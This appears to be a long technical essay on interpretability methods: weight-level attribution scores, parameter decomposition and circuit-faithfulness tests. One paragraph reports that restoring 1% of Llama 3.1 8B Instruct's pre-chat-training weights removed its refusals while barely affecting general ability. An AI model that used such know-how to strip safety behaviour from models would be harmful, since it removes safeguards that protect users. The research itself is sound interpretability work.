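The first tile is helpful but contains a harmful entry, 0.5, which pushes the output past its target. The second tile is harmful even though both of its entries are helpful. The two entries mostly cancel, so removing either leaves a large error, while removing both leaves no error.

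Splitting a single weight can also produce a piece whose effect has the opposite sign from the whole weight's. If a weight is 3 and the loss is (w − 2)², deleting the weight raises the loss from 1 to 4, so the weight is helpful. If the analyst writes it as 2 + 1, deleting the piece of size 1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0, so that piece is harmful. The first definition of interference separates out this excess, while the second leaves it in place.

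There is evidence that useful matrices in real models contain harmful parts. *The Truth is in There* (2023) reports that removing the weaker singular directions from certain matrices, especially in later MLP layers, made language models better at answering questions. Some of the removed directions encoded very common words, or other answers of the same type as the correct one. The directions that encode common words could be helpful under a different loss, since a model may well need those words to predict ordinary text.

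Whether a weight is helpful always depends on the loss and data used to measure it. Arora and colleagues used their learned scores to find the weight changes responsible for refusals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta chat model. Restoring 1% of its weights to their values before chat training was enough to remove the refusals. Those changes had helped the model refuse requests, but undoing them barely affected its scores on tests of general ability.

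### Deleting a virtual weight is not an edit

A virtual weight generally cannot be deleted on its own, even when a negative helpfulness score suggests that deleting it would improve the model. In the three-feature example, the nine virtual weights form a matrix of rank 2, because everything passes through two numbers. Setting one of the −0.5 entries to zero raises the rank to 3. A network with a two-number bottleneck cannot have virtual weights of rank 3, so no change to the original matrices would delete that entry and leave the rest alone.

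Turner and colleagues therefore measured helpfulness in the expanded model, where each weight can change separately. The result is still informative about the original model, because both versions compute the same function before anything is removed. But an edit to the original would change many virtual weights together, so you can't predict its effect from the helpfulness of just one.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid this problem by ablating the network's own weight entries. This also lets them test a description of when a weight matters. They delete the weight everywhere, restore it only at positions that fit the description, and check how much of the lost performance returns. If the description is good, at least 75% should return, and restoring the weight only at the other positions should recover no more than 25%.

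Real entries pose a different difficulty in ordinary dense models because each one has very little effect. Many sampled weights in the sparse models changed the loss by at least 10⁻⁴ nats, but none did in Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. Near the noise limit of 10⁻⁶, even the sign of a score may be meaningless.

### One weight at a time

Effectiveness and helpfulness both measure the effect of removing a single weight from an otherwise complete model. Pruning removes millions of weights together, so the interactions between them matter, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge when they estimate how many helpful weights the model needs. Their pruning curves capture these joint effects because they removed all the low-scoring weights before computing the loss, but the scores that determined the pruning order measure each weight's effect separately.

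The evaluation by Olah and colleagues has the same limitation. To compute the total benefit of the weights that a score selects, they added up the separate ablation effects instead of testing the selected weights together. Arora and colleagues ran the joint test on their version of the toy network, keeping only the k highest-scoring virtual weights and measuring the loss for many values of k. Their learned ranking gave the smoothest curve, and at some values of k the loss was lower than with all the weights, because the ranking had placed harmful interference last and those weights were left out. The other scores handled the interference weights much worse.

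This suggests that learning a joint ranking could also improve on effectiveness in a transformer. But the toy network has 16,384 virtual weights, and the expanded transformer has about 20,000 times as many. A better ranking would also still order the same list of connections.

### Why Turner and colleagues want a better basis

Turner and colleagues doubt that sharper scores would help much, largely because of their helpfulness estimates. Helpfulness is the most direct measure of what a single weight does, and it indicates that tens of percent of the weights are useful. Pruning by effectiveness can already reduce the weights to a similar proportion before the loss rises much. They also found that effectiveness gives results similar to a version of the older expected attribution, and they tried several variants without much gain. If so many connections really are useful, no ranking can get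 rid of them, and the remaining option is to describe the model with different units, which they call a better basis.

The choice of basis can greatly change the number of weights. Suppose each of 100 French word fragments raises the logits of 100 French continuations by the same amount. Describing this as direct connections between tokens and logits takes 10,000 weights, all of which may be helpful. An intermediate unit that stands for French reduces the count to 200, with 100 connections in and 100 out. Turner and colleagues suggest that units for languages or parts of speech might simplify their model in this way.

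The argument about sharper scores is strongest for scores that consider one weight at a time, and it leaves some room for joint rankings. The answer also depends on how much loss an analyst will accept, as the 2.43% estimate shows. Still, a different experiment supports the argument, because the choice of what to compare mattered far more than the formula. When Gong and colleagues searched for backup heads, replacing their Fisher-based measure with plain distance between logits reduced their success at ranking a backup above another head from 94% to about 91%. Measuring only in the intact model, without first removing the main heads, reduced it to 60%.

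Finding better units may require more than regrouping the existing connections. Olah and colleagues describe a network that must multiply each of two features by 2, where the features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. One weight of 2 is enough for both. If we divide that weight into one part for each feature, the parts must add up to 2, but each feature needs the full 2. Treating the weight as a single part that serves both features may be better, but Olah and colleagues note that this becomes less natural when features share only some of their weights.

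Turner and colleagues see their scores as a way to recognize a good basis once someone finds it. In such a basis, the vast majority of weights would be ineffective or harmful, and the few others would be helpful and simple enough to read.

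## Letting an optimization choose the parts

Parameter decomposition is meant to find a good set of parts automatically. The analyst specifies what good parts must do, and an optimization adjusts the parts until they do it. The analyst doesn't have to decide in advance whether to divide the weights into heads, neurons or tiles.

### From gradients to random removals

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three criteria for the parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part should be simple, with low rank and few layers involved.

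Braun and colleagues define each part as a vector with one entry for every weight in the network, so a part can extend across layers. Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues argue that a single vector in weight space holds this fact, and that removing it should not change the network's output on inputs that don't use the fact.

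For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It keeps the k parts with the highest estimates, runs the network on those alone, and trains them to reproduce the original output. A penalty on singular values pushes these parts toward low rank. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks.

The earlier method took too much computation to use on much larger networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (June 2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, point out that every part takes as much memory as the whole network, that the analyst has to guess k, and that gradients are often a poor guide to what removing a part would do. Their method uses rank-one parts that each belong to a single matrix. It decides which parts matter by shrinking parts by random amounts and checking whether the output stays the same, instead of relying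 on gradients. It succeeded on the same toy networks and on two harder ones.

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published an adversarial version and applied it to a complete language model, their four-layer test network. The network has 67 million parameters, including those outside the 24 matrices they decomposed.

### The adversarial method, step by step

The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one parts and a remainder:

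W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

The remainder Δ is whatever the parts don't cover, so the parts and Δ add up exactly to the original weights even before training is finished. Unlike the parts, Δ can have any rank, so it could contain a lot of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues discourage this by penalizing the size of Δ and training the network to work with or without it.

Every part has a causal importance g at every position in the text. A value of 0 means that removing the part there, fully or partly, does not change the network's output, while a value of 1 means that the part has to stay. Measuring these values directly would take far too many runs, so a second network predicts them from the activations that enter the 24 matrices. Judging by its dimensions, this second network has about 540 million parameters, 19 times the number of weights it helps decompose.

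To test the predictions, the method multiplies each part by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always has a mask of 1, so it stays intact. A part with importance 0.6 can have any mask from 0.6 to 1, and a part with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. The remainder has importance 0 everywhere. Ideally, the masked network would give the same output as the original for every choice of r.

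Training can't cover every combination of removals, so it samples them in two ways. Stochastic sampling draws each r at random. Adversarial sampling uses a separate optimizer, the adversary, which adjusts the r's by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible. Random draws mostly measure a decomposition's average error, which can be low even when a few combinations ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found such combinations when they trained without the adversary. They also kept the random draws, mainly to keep training from stalling early on.

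The full loss has five terms:

| Loss term | What it penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under the adversary's masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | The same divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | High importance, summed over all parts and positions | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Parts that are important at many positions | 0.0001 |
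| Remainder size | The mean squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The importance term sums gᵖ over the parts, where g is a part's importance and the exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the sum at p = 2, but 0.40 at p = 0.4. By the end of training, the term is therefore closer to a count of the parts with nonzero importance.

Separating two mechanisms that fit in one part does not reduce this term. Suppose one mechanism reads direction a, another reads direction b, and both write direction u. Their sum, u(a + b)ᵀ, has rank one. If the network needs them at different positions, the term has the same value for the merged part as for two separate parts. One theoretical construction has 64 rank-one circuits in layers only 21 numbers wide, and groups of eight of them add up to a rank-one matrix.

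The frequency term raises the penalty on the merged part because it penalizes each use more when a part is important more often. In a training batch of 32,768 positions, a part that is fully important at half of them incurs a penalty of about 14 at each of those positions, compared with about 13 if two parts divide them equally. Bushnaq and colleagues added the term partly because they had noticed parts that seemed to have two unrelated functions, one for inputs along v and another for inputs in the opposite direction.

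### Why every combination of removals must work

A weaker test would remove all the unimportant parts at once and check the output. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a useless decomposition that would pass. It has one part for each training input, which gives the right output when it is the only part present and is marked as important only on that input. One last part, never marked as important, makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition reproduces every training output, but it is a lookup table unrelated to how the network works.

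Inventing separate parts for each input fails when other combinations of parts are also considered, because leaving on some of the parts invented for other inputs changes the output. For a given input, a part is therefore unimportant only if removing it does not change the output, whichever other unimportant parts are present.

A 2 by 2 matrix with 5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere multiplies every vector in the plane by 5. Suppose the network stores 108 features as directions spread evenly around this plane, and only one is active at a time. We could propose one part per feature, 5vᵢvᵢᵀ, where vᵢ is the unit vector in feature i's direction. When feature i is active, its own part gives the correct output, 5vᵢ, and the other 107 parts seem unnecessary.

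But the 108 parts add up to 270 times the identity matrix instead of 5 times, so the remainder is −265 times the identity. If the adversary keeps all 108 parts and removes the remainder, the output is 270vᵢ. If it keeps the remainder and removes the other 107 parts, the output is −260vᵢ.

Dividing every part by 54 corrects the sum, but then a feature's own part supplies only 1/54 of the output, and nearly all the parts are important for every feature. Two parts, one for each axis, produce the same output with at most two in use, so the optimization should select them.

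The 108 parts lack mechanistic faithfulness, because no change to the matrix could remove its response to one feature without changing its responses to the other 107.

The requirement also blocks two tricks that defeat ordinary scores. One is to split a useful weight into 100 pieces that each fall below a threshold. Because the permitted combinations include removing all 100 pieces together, every piece must have an importance close to 1 to protect the output, which raises the minimality penalty from 1 to nearly 100. Bushnaq and colleagues had already noted that, in the stochastic method, splitting an important part in two leaves both halves important.

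The other trick is to split the identity matrix into two parts with canceling terms, −t and t. When x₂ is the only active input, the network needs only one part if t = 0, but it needs both if t = 1,000 because the large terms have to cancel.

The choice of test also matters in the language model. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the parts it uses to predict ">" after "< u , v". Fourteen parts were enough for the right prediction when they switched off everything else, but those 14 failed completely under adversarial removals.

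They also found a larger set that held up under adversarial removals, including five output parts from one attention layer. Removing that layer's output parts from the original model at the last position lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the larger set left the probability at about 1 when all the unimportant parts were off, but it fell to 0.021, close to the original model's result, when the adversary controlled the unimportant parts.

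Parameter decomposition requires more than mechanistic faithfulness. Suppose a network has mechanisms A, B and C. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that some setting of the weights runs A and B without C, and likewise for the other combinations. Parameter decomposition also requires that we can reach every such setting by subtracting fixed parts from the original weights.

It is unclear whether real networks allow this. When several inputs feed one ReLU neuron, the effect of each depends on how close the others bring the neuron to its threshold. Subtracting the weights of one mechanism could therefore disturb another.

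### The same count, but different parts

Roughly 10,000 parts were still in use, or live, after training, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical position, about 205 parts, or 2.1% of the live ones, had any importance. The first layer had 3,709 live parts, while the second had only 848.

The original model's loss was 2.71. With every part switched on and the remainder removed, it was 2.72, and under random masks it was 2.84. Keeping only the parts with nonzero importance raised it to 2.94. This increase is larger than it looks, because the original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after only 11.8% of its training.

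If the parts reflect real structure, offering the method more of them shouldn't change how many it uses. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with half, one, two and four times the original number of parts. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. (This test counts a part as live if it is active at least once per million tokens, so the totals aren't comparable with the 10,000 above.)

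Transcoders used nearly all their features, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. With more features, a transcoder can replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which makes its description of each input sparser. In a smaller transcoder with a separate dictionary for each layer, 57.0% of the features had more than one match in the larger version, compared with 2.7% for parameter decomposition.

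The 2.7% is weaker evidence than the flat count. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.5 between write directions, but in runs that differed only in their random seed, the average similarity between a part's write direction and its closest counterpart was 0.48. Many parts may therefore have had few multiple matches because they had few matches at all. Bushnaq and colleagues report similar results for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which partly addresses this concern.

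The seed comparison also shows that runs can agree on the number of parts without agreeing on what they are:

| Average similarity to the closest counterpart | Across seeds |
|---|---|
| Decomposition, write directions | 0.48 |
| Decomposition, read directions | 0.52 |
| Decomposition, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |

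Before training, the averages for the decomposition were about 0.13 for directions and 0.01 for whole matrices, so the runs do agree more than expected by chance. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these numbers. They suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, and they consider mechanistic faithfulness more important than consistency across seeds.

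The top-ranked part in one run may have no close counterpart in the next, so a ranking of parts depends partly on the seed. The number of parts in use and the measured effect of a particular edit on the original model are safer to report.

### Three ways of counting active parts

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP layers at once, using either their decomposition or transcoders, and measured the rise in loss for a given number of active parts. A rank-one part is not the same kind of object as a transcoder feature, so they counted in three ways:

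- Active parts per module, where a module is one weight matrix for the decomposition and one layer's set of features for a transcoder.
- Active parts per reconstructed MLP output. This takes account of the two matrices that the decomposition uses in each MLP, and of cross-layer transcoder features that write to several layers.
- Total active parameters. A rank-one part of an MLP matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, while a feature that reads and writes within one layer has only 1,536. A cross-layer feature that writes to all four layers also has 3,840.

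For a given sparsity, the decomposition had the smaller rise in loss under all three ways of counting. If this had been true under only one, the result could have been due to that choice of count.

The decomposition also had the advantage of being trained on the final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, the decomposition no longer did best everywhere.

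Each method was tested in several settings. In the clean setting, each replacement layer receives the original model's activations. In the error-propagating setting, it receives activations already altered by earlier replacements. In a third setting, only one layer is replaced at a time.

| Method | Rise in loss, clean | Rise in loss, error-propagating |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained in the clean setting | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
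| Per-layer transcoders trained in the error-propagating setting | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The decomposition stayed in the same range when Bushnaq and colleagues replaced one layer at a time. They conclude that transcoders trained on the final output learn to compensate for one particular pattern of errors instead of copying what each layer does. They expect a faithful decomposition to have a somewhat higher loss in any single setting.

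The transcoders' failures support that conclusion. But some of the decomposition's stability comes from its training, which covered many patterns of partial removal. Transcoders trained in a mixture of settings might also be more stable.

### A local score and an end-to-end score

Each part has a local score as well as a causal importance. The local score, called subcomponent activation, measures how strongly a part responds to the current activations x:

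activation = ‖u‖ · vᵀx.

Doubling u and halving v changes neither the part nor this score. Reversing the signs of both u and v also leaves the part unchanged, but it reverses the sign of the score. The sign for a single input therefore has no meaning on its own, although a difference in sign between two inputs does.

A part can have a large activation and still have no causal importance, because later layers may suppress its effect. Superposition also makes many parts respond slightly to inputs unrelated to their function. Activation is useful for seeing what a part responds to, and causal importance for deciding whether an explanation of the output needs to include it.

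Like Fisher effectiveness, causal importance depends on the output distribution and does not distinguish helpful parts from harmful ones. But it applies to a single position and accounts for the effect of removing several parts together.

It also doesn't measure how much damage removing a part would do. A value of 1 means only that the part can't be removed safely. In the bracket example, removing one important MLP part lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. An analyst who wants to rank important parts by their effect still has to ablate them.

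Bushnaq and colleagues describe their importance values as largely binary, and propose training future values to show which parts to drop first as more error is allowed. They also found that very small importance values are mostly noise. They gave a language model several texts on which a part is active and one on which it isn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Ignoring importance values below 0.1 improved the results dramatically, and the decomposition then did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer.

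### When the adversary takes more steps

The biggest weakness in the results is that the parts with zero importance are not always safe to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original model while the adversary took more and more optimization steps:

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

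A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than that, even though every part with importance 1 is still intact.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose a network has 10,000 idle circuits, each adding either 0.001 or −0.001 to an output at random. Together they typically change the output by about 0.1. If the adversary keeps only the positive ones, they add about 5. The idle circuits would then seem important, even though a typical selection of them barely changes the output.

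To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same r for a given part across all 128 text sequences in the evaluation batch, so it can't adapt its removals to the noise in each one. That makes the 40.2 harder to dismiss, because a single choice of removals did that much damage on average across the batch. They accept that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and think much better results are possible.

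They suggest requiring enough robustness to cover the removals an analyst would realistically make. This is a reasonable standard for a specific edit, which the analyst can test directly. It helps less with combining explanations of many inputs into an account of the whole model, and they do not know how much robustness this would need.

### What the analyst still chooses

The optimization chooses the borders between parts, but the analyst still chooses the loss weights. If the importance term has too much weight, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model poorly. If it has too little, too many parts are active at once. Too little weight on the frequency term tends to produce fewer parts, each with several functions. The 205 active parts per position therefore depend on these settings as well as on the network. The capacity test does not address this, because it varies the number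 of available parts and not the loss weights.

The rank-one form is also a choice. A mechanism that spans several matrices has to be assembled afterward by grouping parts that tend to be important at the same positions. This grouping can miss attention mechanisms whose query and key parts act at different positions. Bushnaq and colleagues also didn't carefully tune the setting that determines how large the groups become.

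Rank-one parts can also make the removal test too strict. Two parts of the same mechanism might be safe to remove together but not separately, and the method would then mark both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a principled measure of how simple a part is and have no reason to think their loss terms are the best ones.

If we replace a value matrix V with GV and the output matrix O with OG⁻¹, every rank-one part stays rank one, and the network's output is unchanged with the same masks. For given importance values, this reparameterization changes only one of the five loss terms, the penalty on the remainder's entries. Training could still reach a different solution because the optimizer's steps depend on the coordinates.

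### Larger models and narrower targets

The adversarial method could be difficult to scale up. *Weights Read and Write Features* reports that on one MLP matrix of Gemma-2-2B, parts from the adversarial method scored 0.20 on an intruder test, which is chance level, while parts from the paper's own method scored 0.62. The adversarial method's parts also overlapped much more in the tokens that activated them, with an average pairwise overlap of 0.44 compared with 0.03.

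The paper argues that a training signal from the final output is too indirect in a deep network. Its method links every part to a feature of the model's activations and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output. Adding this training objective to the adversarial method improved its results, but not to the level of the paper's method.

The new method doesn't train its parts to add up to the original weights or to withstand removal in arbitrary combinations. It omits those training objectives because they had mixed or negative effects in its tests, so it has less protection against narrow, invented parts, even if its parts are easier to describe. The adversarial method also needs careful tuning for each new model, which could explain some of the gap between the two methods.

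*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) keeps the adversarial removals but decomposes only the mechanisms that the network uses on a chosen set of inputs. The rest of each matrix stays in one large remainder.

The target inputs cover only some of the directions that activations can take, so if the method trained on them alone, what a part does in the other directions would be arbitrary. The method therefore also trains on ordinary text. The adversary can remove the remainder only on the target inputs, so the parts have to perform the computation there without it. The importance penalty applies to both kinds of text, which pushes mechanisms that the model never uses on the target inputs into the remainder.

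Vigouroux and Sharkey tested whether the parts depend on the choice of target. In the same four-layer model, they decomposed the computation on "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", first together and then separately. The joint decomposition had 77 parts, and 69 of them had a strong match in at least one of the separate decompositions. Joint runs with different random seeds also agreed well, especially on read directions.

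They then targeted CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. This took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. A model made only of those parts had a divergence of about 0.6 from the original on CSS, but at least 2 on every other language tested.

Editing is a harder test because training does not optimize for it. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the write direction of one part so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but they had picked a task that looked easy, and a LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects.

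In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the write directions of parts specific to the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The model then completed the first with "pd" and the second with "np", and most other predictions barely changed. In a separate experiment, they erased one completion by ablating the parts specific to it, with very little effect on other text. When they decomposed the same prompts without the ordinary text, removing any of the resulting parts had large side effects.

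Short memorized phrases are relatively easy to edit, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect broader knowledge to be harder. They also warn about redundancy. If either of two mechanisms can do a job alone, the penalty on importance favors marking only one as important. In the targeted method, the other can end up in the remainder. An analyst who deletes the marked mechanism may then find that the model still does the job, as happened in GPT-2 small when backup heads took over.

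## How a choice of parts can produce a good score, and tests that reveal it

A method that learns its parts searches for the decomposition that best meets its criteria. Analysts run a similar search by hand when they try heads, then neurons, then singular directions, and report whichever gives the clearest result. Searching until the score looks good games the score, even if nobody means to mislead anyone. The more decompositions analysts try, the better the best one will look, even if none reveals anything about the network. If a meaningless decomposition passes some test 5% of the time, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance that at least one passes.

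Much of the evidence comes from research on circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that performs a task roughly as well as the whole network. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches the network. To find a circuit, an analyst must decide what counts as a part and what to put in place of everything left out.

### Six routes to a better score

Researchers often report a circuit's size as a percentage of all parts, and dividing the network more finely can lower that percentage. Suppose a network needs 5 of its 10 parts, or 50%. If the analyst splits each of the 5 unneeded parts into 100 pieces, the network needs 5 of 505 parts, or about 1%. Fine pieces can also fall below an importance threshold when tested one at a time, as happened when we cut the single weight into 100 pieces.

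Counting something large as one part can also produce a good score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) treated attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, with an edge wherever one node reads another's output. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task and tested each in two ways. The first test kept only the edges in the circuit. The second kept every outgoing edge of any node with at least one edge in the circuit, and accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher. The circuits were the same in both tests, but the second let information through edges that the search had discarded.

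Favorable coordinates can make a circuit look small. A signal along one axis of the residual stream uses one coordinate, but after a rotation it may use all of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero and found circuits about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Their nodes are individual neurons, attention channels and coordinates of the residual stream. Sparse training forces a model to use few connections in these coordinates, whereas dense training does little to align the residual stream with them. Some of the sixteenfold gap may therefore come from the choice of coordinates. The stored coordinates of dense models aren't always bad, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP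 neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few learned directions.

If the effects of two nodes cancel, a search for small circuits can discard both, even though the network relies on each of them. In a comment on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a researcher who works on parameter decomposition warns that in a large enough network, choosing which nodes to delete this way can produce almost any result with very few nodes.

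A convenient ablation baseline can also produce a good score. The baseline is the value that replaces a deleted part, usually zero, the part's average over some text (mean ablation) or its value on a different input (resample ablation). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such choices matter for the name circuit in GPT-2 small. The original study mean-ablated every head outside the circuit and recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues varied the replacement value, the token positions and whether they ablated nodes or edges, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave much higher scores than dividing the circuit's average preference by the full model's.

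The baseline also determines what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation preserves this information, so the edge looks unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and makes the edge look essential. Three automatic methods had seemed unable to recover the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly when Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it.

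Finally, a choice of parts can score well when the test distribution is so narrow that a wrong rule gives the same answers as the right one. Drori found this problem in circuits that looked convincing.

### Small, readable and unfaithful

Gao and colleagues trained sparse models on Python code. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the task loss at a target, usually 0.15, with every deleted node fixed at its average value. The circuit for choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Across the tasks, the circuits worked on their own, and deleting them severely damaged the model's performance.

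Another circuit passed a harder test. This circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the average and make the model misjudge the depth. The complete model did make this mistake. The correct prediction is much better evidence for the circuit than its accuracy on its task, because the search for a small circuit did not optimize for that prediction.

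Drori trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the circuits looked readable. But several tests suggested that the circuits did not show what the models were doing.

One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to follow a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Drori's search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Circuit size is therefore somewhat informative, but a small circuit that works is weak evidence that the model has a mechanism for the task.

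Nodes could also behave differently in a circuit than in the full model. In one circuit, a node responded to female names, although it responded to male names in the full model. In another, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the text, although it focused on the name in the full model. The circuit did not need that focus because its remaining value nodes responded to almost nothing except names.

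The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the gender of the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by predicting the pronoun of the gender opposite to the second name. The full model could not have been using that shortcut, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender. Of 100 searches from different random starts, 77 reached a low enough loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender.

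Normalization may be partly responsible. Deleting nodes shrinks the signal in the residual stream, and the final normalization scales it back up, so a few remaining nodes can have as large an effect on the output as many did before. When Drori fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. They also handled same-gender sentences better in one model but worse in another.

These results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. They also don't directly refute the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because Drori replaced deleted nodes with zeros instead of averages. Drori switched to zeros because they gave smaller circuits. With averages, the circuits for choosing between "he" and "she" had about 100 nodes, and Drori now thinks those larger circuits may have been more faithful.

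### Many explanations of one behavior

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to check every possible circuit. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

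They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's variables should. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. The test for circuits was also fairly weak, because Méloux and colleagues deleted everything outside a circuit at once. Deleting different combinations of those outside parts would probably rule out some of the 85 circuits.

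The copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues show a similar problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted separate circuits for four groups of words, from rare to very common. In the largest model, overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) averaged only 0.385 between two circuits for the same group and 0.366 between circuits for different groups. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and an analyst could easily conclude that the model copies rare and common words differently.

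Testing each circuit on the other groups' words did not support that conclusion. Edges found for only one group improved accuracy on the other groups' words 81% to 97% as much as on that group's words, depending on the model. To check that the analysis could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two distinct rules, and it separated the two rules.

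### Putting nodes, edges and neurons on one scale

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, convert different kinds of parts to a single measure of size. Including a node costs as much as including all its outgoing edges. Including some of a node's neurons costs the corresponding fraction of those edges. The size of a circuit C is therefore

|C| = Σ |Nᵤ ∩ N_C| / |Nᵤ|,

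where the sum runs over the circuit's edges, u is the node at the start of each edge, Nᵤ is the set of neurons in that node, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. "Neuron" means any single coordinate of a node's output.

Suppose a node has 40 outgoing edges and an output of 768 numbers. The whole node counts as 40 edges, a single edge counts as 1, and 192 of the 768 coordinates, across all 40 outgoing edges, count as 10. Dividing the total count by the number of edges in the network gives a percentage.

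MIB also prevents analysts from choosing the circuit size that gives the best score. It measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and computes two areas from the results. Methods score well on the area under the faithfulness curve by finding helpful parts. They score well on the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, where lower is better, by finding every part with a strong effect, including harmful ones.

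By the second measure, the best node-based method scored 0.27 on the name task in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.03 for the corresponding edge-based method and 0.75 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues think node-based circuits do badly because adding a node also adds many edges. Counting every node as one part would hide those extra edges.

The conversion doesn't remove every dependence on the analyst's choices. Rotating a node's output can spread a signal from one coordinate across all 768, so that it counts as the whole node instead of 1/768 of it. Every edge also counts equally, however many parameters it depends on.

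### Seven tests

The routes to a better score suggest tests that an analyst can run before trusting a result.

| Test | Input | Step | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the weights | A model and a copy with different weights but the same function | Score the matching parts in both | The ranking or the decision changes |
| Split and merge | A list of scored parts | Split some parts, merge others and repeat the analysis with the same rules | The conclusion changes |
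| Ablate jointly | The parts marked as unnecessary | Remove them all together, in random groups and in the worst groups an optimizer can find | Some groups do far more damage than predicted |
| Compare with random parts | The chosen parts and the search that found them | Give random decompositions of equal size the same search | They score about as well |
| Count the size | A full description of the parts | Convert it to bits or parameters | The advantage disappears |
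| Report the range | Rules for which decompositions are admissible | Score many decompositions that follow the rules | The conclusion holds for only some of them |
| Fix the parts first | Two separate samples of data | Choose the parts on one sample and score them once on the other | The score drops sharply |

Rewriting the weights takes little work and can expose large problems, since Kim proved that rescaling alone can produce any ranking of the heads by raw gradient length. Joint ablation takes more work because it must cover many combinations of parts, and researchers can use adversarial masks to search for the worst ones.

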